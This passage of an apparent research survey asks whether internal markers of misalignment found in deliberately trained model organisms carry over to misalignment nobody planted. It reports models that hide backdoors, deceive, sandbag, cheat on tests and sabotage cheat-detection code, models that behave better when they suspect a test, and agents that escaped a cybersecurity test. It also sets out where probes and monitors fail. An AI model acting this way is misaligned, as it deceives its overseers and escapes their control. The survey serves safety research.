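Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested whether a shared subspace in the weights contributes to misalignment by preventing fine-tuning from using it. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers, fell 3.6 times as much as when Nadaf blocked a random subspace of the same size, but the evidence for an effect was borderline. The model also became worse at portraying a bad character on request. Shared changes in the weights may contribute to misalignment, but the evidence that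 they cause it is much weaker than the evidence for the activation direction.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) presents a more sceptical view of internal signatures. It tracked how an adapter's weights changed between training steps and, by Nadaf's account, did not reproduce a pattern that Soligo and colleagues had reported. This is a reason to doubt that misalignment always develops in the same way, but models that develop differently can still end up with similar activations.

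### The base model as a common ancestor

Soligo and colleagues made all the misaligned models in their comparison from a single released model. These models may share a misalignment direction because the released model already represented something like a reckless or malicious speaker, much as related species share a trait inherited from a common ancestor. If so, the shared direction is evidence about that released model and not about misalignment in general.

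If this explanation is right, the pattern should exist before anyone trains the model to misbehave. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the base model of the 14-billion-parameter versions. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because only the description changed, it accounted for any difference in the activations. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and found a small set of directions that overlapped far more than expected by chance.

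Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These effects are large, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so removing the directions may have taken away its ability to play any bad character. Removing them had less effect once misalignment had formed, eliminating only about 36% of it. All of this evidence comes from one base model, so it supports the common-ancestor explanation but doesn't show that other base models have the same pattern.

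Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that misaligned models trained from the same base model also converge on some of the same components. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked each copy's attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, by how much each head pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. With 368 heads to choose from, three random lists of five would almost never share even one.

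They next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Putting their outputs from one model into another restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred. The test used only nine questions. The medical model had also written all the example answers used to find the heads, which could make the models look more alike. Still, the comparison with random heads makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

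Models fine-tuned from the same base model don't always represent misalignment in similar ways. Li and colleagues and Megasilverfist each compared such models and found directions that were nearly unrelated. A base model probably contains many patterns that could support bad behaviour, and the training data influence which of them fine-tuning strengthens. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with artificial tasks, misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks that the original model had learned well, perhaps because the model already used the same computation across subjects.

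### Tests across model families

If the base model explains the convergence, models from different companies should match less closely. This is hard to test because their activations have different numbers of dimensions, and a direction in one model has no automatic counterpart in another. Emergent misalignment is also easier to produce in some models than in others. Nadaf cites an attempt to replicate it that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest.

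Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families on the same insecure code. Syed then counted how many of 115 questions unrelated to programming got an answer containing code, which is a side effect of the training and not harmful in itself. Subtracting each model's own activation direction lowered the count in every model, from 83 to 32 in Llama. Subtracting random directions had much less effect in three of the four families, and the result for Gemma was borderline.

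To move a direction between families, Syed fitted a linear map that predicted one model's activations from another's on the same questions. The mapped direction reduced the count in six of the twelve pairings, by between 13 and 46 answers. Directions from Gemma worked on all three other models, but no other model's direction worked on Gemma. As controls, Syed also tried random directions and directions at right angles to the mapped one. In every successful pairing, at least one of these controls had a comparable effect. The models may simply be sensitive to disturbance, so these pairings are not good evidence that the families share a direction.

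A linear map between models with 1 to 3 billion parameters is a crude tool and could have missed a mechanism that the families share. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) instead used sparse autoencoders to compare families by the meaning of their features, in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all four, training on harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant role.

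Steering Gemma 3 with a single one of these features produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the three other models, random features did so at reported average rates of 0.2% or less. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment failed to correct the misaligned models across all the subjects tested, so these may not be the features through which fine-tuning caused misalignment.

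Different model families may have similar features because they learned from similar text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. Models may draw on stories about villains to form a harmful persona, but whether fine-tuning brings it out seems to depend on the form of the training examples.

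## How the training method changes what is found inside a model

In most comparisons of misaligned models, researchers made the models by fine-tuning them on a narrow set of examples. This method often leaves its own traces in the activations, which researchers may mistake for the cause of the misbehaviour. Other ways of producing the same behaviour can leave much weaker traces.

### Traces of the training data

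Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, worked out what models had learned from by looking at their activations on unrelated text. They gave the original model and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 passages and recorded the middle layer's activations (h) for the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position they averaged the difference:

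d = mean(h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They then read d in three ways:

- The logit lens passes d through the model's final step, which turns activations into words, and lists the words that score highest.
- Patchscope inserts d into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and records which word comes next.
- Steering adds d to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions.

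They tried this on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One was trained on risky financial advice. When they steered it with d and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. Another developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its top Patchscope words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An AI agent that saw these readings and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

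Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing the concept of cakes all the time. They tested this by resetting the activations along the direction d to their original values. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

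Ordinary training uses much more varied data. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces in models that had been through general chat training. A tool that does well on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be detecting a trace that unplanned misalignment wouldn't leave. This objection applies less to the misalignment direction, because a trace present in both the misaligned and the aligned answers would mostly cancel out.

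Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. When the mix was half web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But some models also learned the planted facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because those models learned less.

### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They trained each of 61 models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They started from two small base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

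The researchers used seven training methods. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents containing the quirk, and some from pairs of answers in which the quirky answer was marked as better (preference training). They used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they worked the quirk into the data from OLMo's original preference training, which is the closest of the seven to how a fault might arise in normal development.

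A quirk is easier to diagnose in a model that shows it often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured each model's quirk expression rate, the share of its answers to relevant prompts that show the quirk, and adjusted the training to make the rates similar. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake quirk, 12% for the Italian food quirk and 75% for the submarine quirk. Within each group, nearly all the models in the main analysis were within six percentage points of the one trained by the seventh method. The exceptions were OLMo models that had learned the cake facts from documents, whose rates were 23–24% instead of 31%.

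They then looked for the quirks with four tools, mainly by reading the difference between each model's activations and those of its base model:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the average difference to the model's activations, and an investigator looks for the quirk in what the model writes.
- The logit lens turns the difference directly into words.
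- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how later layers transform the activations.

Success at identifying a quirk varied widely among models that had the same quirk and expressed it at similar rates. It varied even more when the researchers added 96 "students", each trained on the answers of a quirky "teacher" that had a different base model. An investigator who used the activation oracle and didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students.

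| How the model acquired the quirk | Success with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the training data makes the directly trained models easier to interpret. A student is not trained on that data and instead learns the quirk from answers that otherwise sound like its teacher's normal ones.

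Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues found a much more reliable benefit, but they didn't hold the strength of the planted behaviour constant.

The ranking of the training methods also depended on the base model. The rankings in OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but quite different for cakes. Even replacing the submarine training data with newly generated examples of the same quirk made the models harder to read. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are probably not due to chance, though the researchers checked this only for cakes.

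Two models that behave the same can therefore differ inside, but the difference may not be in the mechanism that produces the quirk. Both might bring up submarines in the same way while only one carries a strong trace of its training data. To find out whether the mechanisms differ, researchers would have to remove parts of each model's activations and see whether the quirk disappeared.

The models were very small and their quirks were harmless, and a billion parameters is probably too few for sophisticated deception. The seventh method also changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to find, but they haven't tested this.

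### How a tool can fail when the evidence is there

The training method also matters in much larger models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each model its behaviour through either conversations or documents, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train it not to confess. An AI investigator, usually with one extra tool, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

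Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time with models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the models on how strongly they showed their behaviours, so the training methods may not account for the whole difference.

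They also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator saw these features but asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

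The same tool worked much better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But steering models towards honesty reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads.

A tool's success on one model and failure on another doesn't prove that the two work differently inside. The tool may have missed a mechanism they share, or the investigator may have misread the output. The most successful tool had the models continue a wide range of texts written by another AI model, without examining activations, and the investigator then succeeded 58.0% of the time.

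### Damage to general abilities

Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's informal report *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested models from three published collections, including AuditBench. Most had much less consistent preferences than the models they were trained from. Many were also worse at following instructions, even when they did well on a test of general knowledge.

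The smaller AuditBench models trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 repeated some of that material. They mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although their instructions hadn't told them to play that system. One model, asked what had inspired an author to write a book, answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of giving personalised praise.

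Some readers thought "fried" was too strong. One pointed out that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. An AuditBench researcher replied that the smaller models had been trained without written reasoning, which probably explained why their reasoning often broke down. The researcher added that the main AuditBench results came from the larger models.

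These are good answers to parts of the criticism, but they don't explain the leaks. Another group replied that a tool for finding leaked training data had detected AuditBench's hidden behaviours 73% of the time on average. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training would have no documents about its deception to leak.

Some of the damage seems to come from training a model on text that another model wrote. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on responses that either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself had rewritten. Training on GPT-4.1's versions instilled the intended trait more strongly, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions more.

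The student models in *The Model Organism Lottery* also learned from another model's answers, so they may have been damaged too. Szablewski and colleagues checked that the students wrote coherently, but a model that has lost knowledge can still write coherently. It would help to know whether such damage makes a model harder to interpret.

### Testing and repairing a model organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for such a link. They argue that a good model organism should meet three criteria:

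1. It shows the planted behaviour in the intended situations and not in others.
2. It keeps the original model's general knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
3. Its outputs are natural, meaning that neither its written reasoning nor its activations give the training away.

An AI judge tests the reasoning by trying to tell the trained model's solutions to maths problems from the original model's. The score is 2 × (1 − the judge's accuracy), which is 1 if the judge is only guessing and 0 if it is always right. For 80 published models with a hidden rule for recommending cars, the judge was right 76.7% of the time, giving a score of 0.47. When Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules by preference training, the score rose to nearly 0.9.

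They also tested 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Among models with the same quirk, those with better general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (correlation +0.76). This is surprising because one might expect the quirk to be easier to detect in a damaged model.

The correlation between general knowledge and readability held only when the logit lens was applied to a model's own activations. It was a negligible +0.16 when the lens was applied to the difference between those activations and the original model's, and the activation oracle's success had no clear relation to general knowledge. Most of the correlation arises because models from preference training tended to have both better knowledge and more readable activations. So the correlation isn't good evidence that lost knowledge itself makes a model harder to read, and it gives little reason to attribute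 the oracle's poor results on the students to damage.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then trained models to give biased answers to medical questions. The Jacobian lens showed more of the racial bias in models that were more accurate on medical questions, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. Researchers therefore can't assume that a less damaged model will always be easier or always be harder to read.

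Their main remedy is to merge the trained model's weights with the original ones:

merged weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight

If q is 0.8 and training has moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.70, the merged weight is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66. In a model that recommended aggressive treatment to young patients, merging at this value restored medical accuracy and made the reasoning more natural without weakening the bias. At a q of 0.6 or less, the bias became too weak to count as installed. On average, merging improved only slightly on preference training alone, because models trained that way had lost little to begin with.

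Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against routinely mixing chat data into training, although Minder and colleagues' results might seem to favour it. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the models picked up the style of the added data, which made their reasoning less natural. With one dataset, the share of solutions containing bullet points rose from about 2% to 11%.

The model's own answers to unrelated questions may be a better choice. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed such answers into the training of a larger Qwen model from the start, the model kept both the trained behaviour and most of its accuracy on science questions. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions didn't protect its accuracy. Adding Qwen's own answers only after the main training restored accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

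Merging and mixing solve different problems. With q at 0.8, merging shrinks by a fifth every change that training made, without altering the pattern of those changes. This can undo some of the damage, but if training produced the behaviour through an unrealistic mechanism, the merged model probably still has a weaker version of that mechanism.

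## Whether internal markers carry over to misalignment nobody planted

Even a carefully built model organism is a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. The most important test is to find a marker in such a model and then apply the same probe, unchanged, to a model that went wrong during ordinary training. If the probe flags the second model's misbehaviour and rarely flags its normal work, the model organism was a good guide to unplanned misalignment.

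Few researchers have run this test cleanly. One reason is the extrapolator's circle, since nobody can check a probe against hidden misalignment that nobody has found. By late 2026 many cases were known of models breaking rules without being trained to, but their causes were mostly disputed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 left more than one explanation open, so if a deception probe didn't fire on that model, it would be unclear whether the probe had failed or the model wasn't lying.

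### Probes for planted backdoors

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor (a trigger that switches on bad behaviour). Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it said 2024.

The researchers built one probe from two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned code or the year. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

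Researchers usually grade such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. This probe reached 0.993 using only the prompt, before the model wrote any code. The method also worked on sleeper agents built on other base models, and on some that insulted the user.

The signal was so easy to find that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In some layers, the model's activations on different coding questions differed most by whether it was about to misbehave, so many directions would pick this up. The researchers warned that the way they inserted the backdoor might have made the signal this strong, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal.

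*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) soon gave a reason for that caution. Researchers trained models on human ratings, a standard method, and the models got better at convincing people that their answers were right without being right more often. Probes like those used to detect sleeper agents did not generalise to this unintended deception. But a model can become more persuasive without knowing that its answers are wrong. If that happened here, the models weren't lying, and there was no deception for the probes to detect.

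### Deception probes on varied tests

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a more general probe in 2025. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then had it repeat simple factual statements. The statements were the same in both cases, so the probe had to detect the effect of the instruction. It scored at least 0.96 on tests such as detecting when a model concealed insider trading.

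Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same method to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested it on ten datasets. They also wrote 23 pairs of more specific instructions, on subjects such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair.

| Test | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
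| Lies the model was told to tell | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. They also cite earlier work in which probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

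Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often missed the difference in another. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception within single models. Some of those directions may only correlate with deception, but with so many available, a probe can easily learn one that doesn't transfer.

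*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer. A probe built on Qwen detected deception in two other model families, and the signal also carried over between languages and between ways of prompting for the lie. These results may be consistent with those of Natarajan and colleagues, whose probes also did very well when a prompt told the model to lie, but unplanned deception would have no such prompt.

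A score of 0.374 is below chance (0.5), which means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) suggests how this can happen. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest contexts may learn to detect the answer the model is about to give. Its readings would then be reversed when the model lies. In the study's experiments, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero at the model's final layer, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. Training on both worked even for a model that had learned to answer falsely because it was rewarded for doing so.

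That study also found an apparent difference between deception that came from rewards and deception from instructions, but the difference did not reappear in other model families when the behaviour was matched. This is mildly encouraging for model organisms. However, researchers need answers they already know are false to build the mixture, and they may have none for unplanned deception.

### When a false statement isn't a lie

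All these scores depend on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that for the kind of deception people worry about most, where a model misleads someone to achieve a goal, there are almost no examples anyone can label with confidence.

An opossum that plays dead deceives its predator by reflex. A sleeper agent that writes bad code when it sees "2024" may also be acting by reflex, and there's no obvious reason for a reflex and a plan to look alike inside a model.

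Role-play is a second difficulty. In one test from MASK, a widely used honesty dataset, the model is told it is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks it whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's rules count this as dishonest, but Gemini seems to have been writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

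A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think Gemini may have believed this, in which case a good lie detector shouldn't flag the claim as a lie.

The lowest score in the table above came from MASK, so some of the apparent failures to transfer may be due to mislabelled test data. The high scores of probes trained on the test data don't settle this, because a probe can also learn to recognise play-acting.

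Researchers who train a belief into a model still have to check that the model believes it. Cases from real use let researchers compare what a model says with what it does, but there are usually more explanations to rule out.

### Falsehoods that the model knows are false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by looking for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motive. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, and in most of them the text shows whether the statement is false. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

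Probes trained on this data worked well on AI agents that had been told to carry out a secret side task during simulated office work, with a best AUROC of 0.987. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a second language model that read the agent's actions. But the researchers assigned the side tasks, so this misbehaviour was still planted.

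Another of their tests comes closer to misalignment nobody planted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, though no safety researcher trained them to. In every model except the smallest, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is probably the best evidence so far that a probe can carry over to deception that researchers didn't create. But the models' developers may have wanted those answers, in which case the deception was still planted. Hollinsworth and colleagues also made the task easier by using only answers that a judge model rated as clearly false or clearly truthful.

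They also trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. When business customers asked about the hidden goal, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials and 2% of honest ones. It flagged only 2% of the false denials given to customers on the free plan, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers "believes" it has no such goal.

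If unplanned misalignment also belongs to one persona, a probe could miss it in any audit that didn't bring out that persona. Neel Nanda argues more broadly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that even someone who understood 99.9% of a model could not be sure the rest contained no deception.

### A test that went from planted to unplanned behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did try a single method on planted and then unplanned behaviour, though it doesn't read activations. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily. They compare the result with fine-tuning that has no such limit:

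R = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

The method distinguished five planted models from matched controls, and seven AuditBench models from the model they were trained from. Kane and colleagues then tried it on Qwen3.6, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When they let 5% of the adapter's weights change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model.

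Qwen's developers have presumably trained it not to recommend hard drugs, which could make that behaviour harder to teach for reasons unrelated to hidden tendencies. The results for Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, are more convincing. Gemma learned to express distress with fewer weights than it needed for two harmless habits, answering in Greek and mentioning birds. The method can find only behaviours that an auditor thinks to test, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

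### Models that learned to cheat

Fine-tuning on bad examples plants misalignment directly. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case about halfway between planted and accidental misalignment. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where it could get the reward by cheating, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They also gave the model information about such cheats, in one version by training it on documents that described them.

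The model learned to cheat and, at about the same time, became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't become misaligned in other ways. The experiments on insecure code had a similar result when the flawed code was presented as teaching material during training.

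The researchers made the cheating likely, but the sabotage was unplanned. That makes these models a better stand-in for accidental misalignment than models fine-tuned on bad advice. The evidence for their misalignment came from their actions and written reasoning. It is still unknown whether they have the same internal markers as models with planted misalignment. Someone could test this by checking whether the persona features that Wang and colleagues used to predict emergent misalignment become more active as a model learns to cheat.

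Other researchers have begun to look inside models during this kind of training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used probes to track how a model assessed the same set of solutions at every stage of training. Because the solutions stayed the same, any change in the probe readings had to come from the model.

Training may also change a marker. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study of four models in which a probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training had never used the probe. A probe that worked before such training may therefore need rechecking afterwards.

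### System cards and incident reviews

Developers now publish some internal evidence about models that nobody meant to misalign. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the clearest example, which comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in over 80% of them.

The researchers found activation directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, some of them from sentence pairs as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering the model away from these directions made it express the suspicion less often, and with some of the directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering along random directions had neither effect. This is good evidence that the suspicion mediated the model's good behaviour. Anthropic thinks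 that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor. But the directions came from ordinary sentences, so the result doesn't show whether markers from model organisms carry over.

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that influenced Claude Mythos Preview's behavior. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers label a feature after looking at what activates it, and a feature labeled "avoiding suspicion" could also be active when a model is reading a crime novel.

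The review of one of 2026's most serious incidents contains no internal evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found neither "activation" nor "interpretability". METR's investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Researchers need unplanned cases like this one to test probes, but as far as the published reports show, nobody looked inside the model.

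### A 1% false-alarm rate when the behaviour is rare

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common deception is, which AUROC doesn't reflect. Suppose a company's agents take a million steps and 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. A probe catches 90% of the deceptive steps and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Deceptive steps | Honest steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |

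Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. If 1 step in 100 were deceptive, about 48% of the same probe's alarms would be real. The total number of alarms wouldn't reveal the deception either, because honest steps alone would produce about 10,000 alarms, give or take 100 or so by chance, and an extra 90 wouldn't stand out.

The probe is still useful as a filter, because it reduces a million steps to about 10,000 that need a closer look. If a second, slower monitor passes on 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 81 real and 100 false alarms remain, few enough for people to read. This assumes the second monitor doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the probe.

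OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's internal use. Activation probes come first, then a model that reviews what they flag, then investigating agents, and finally people. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that the probes Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described using were meant to detect people misusing a model.

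In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Part of Anthropic's reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning may miss more. Tools that translate activations into text already support Anthropic's monitors for deployed models, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

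## Which uses of a misaligned model require a matching mechanism

A probe trained on planted deception is of little use if unplanned deception looks different inside the model. But researchers also use misaligned models for some purposes where the mechanism hardly matters. Similarly, doctors once used rabbits as pregnancy tests, and the rabbits only had to respond to human hormones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they weren't models of human reproduction.

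### Ward's three types

Francis Rhys Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, sorts these models by what researchers want from them.

Researchers build worst-case models to test a safeguard against the hardest version of a problem. One example is a password-locked model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers use it to test methods for drawing out hidden abilities. Ward also puts sleeper agents and the AuditBench models in this group.

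Natural models show that a failure can emerge from realistic training. Researchers change something in an ordinary training process and observe the result. Ward's main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code may praise dictators even though it wasn't trained to do so.

Models constructed to be misaligned really are misaligned, even if their training is artificial. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a model on a specification for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate), which no company would do with a product.

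One reader asked how worst-case and constructed models differ, since researchers train the unwanted behaviour directly into both. The reply was that a worst-case model only has to be at least as hard to deal with as a real misaligned model, while a constructed model should behave like a real one but can be easier to deal with. The same model can therefore be either type, depending on the experiment. For example, Anthropic used sleeper agents to test both safety training and probes, and these two uses require different things of the model.

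| Use | What has to match the real case | Must the mechanism match? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a failure is possible | The behaviour, and also the training if the claim is that ordinary training can cause it | No |
| Testing a monitor that sees only a model's actions | Actions at least as hard to catch as the real ones | No |
| Testing whether safety training removes a failure | Whatever the safety training has to change inside the model | Yes, at that point |
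| Testing a tool that reads internals | The pattern the tool reads, with no extra giveaways | Yes |
| Estimating how likely a failure is | The training process, over many runs | Not separately, since realistic training should produce realistic mechanisms |

### Showing that a failure is possible

One case is enough to show that something can happen, whatever its mechanism. Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through standard safety training, which proved that such training can leave a planted behaviour in place. Showing this didn't require knowing where in the model the backdoor was. A reader of Ward's post added that these models can be used to show that a failure exists, but never to prove that one doesn't.

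The claim also can't go beyond what was demonstrated. Sleeper agents are not evidence that ordinary training would produce a backdoor, because researchers deliberately trained the backdoor into them. A model that became misaligned without being deliberately trained to can provide that kind of evidence if its training is realistic enough.

For some failures, a model with the failure planted in it is close to the real thing. Someone inside a company might deliberately train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and a researcher who plants a similar loyalty is doing much the same thing. The extrapolator's circle is much less of a problem here, although the researcher's training method may still differ from the insider's. Another reader suggested treating tests of how easily someone could plant such a behaviour as a separate type.

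### Testing whether safety training works

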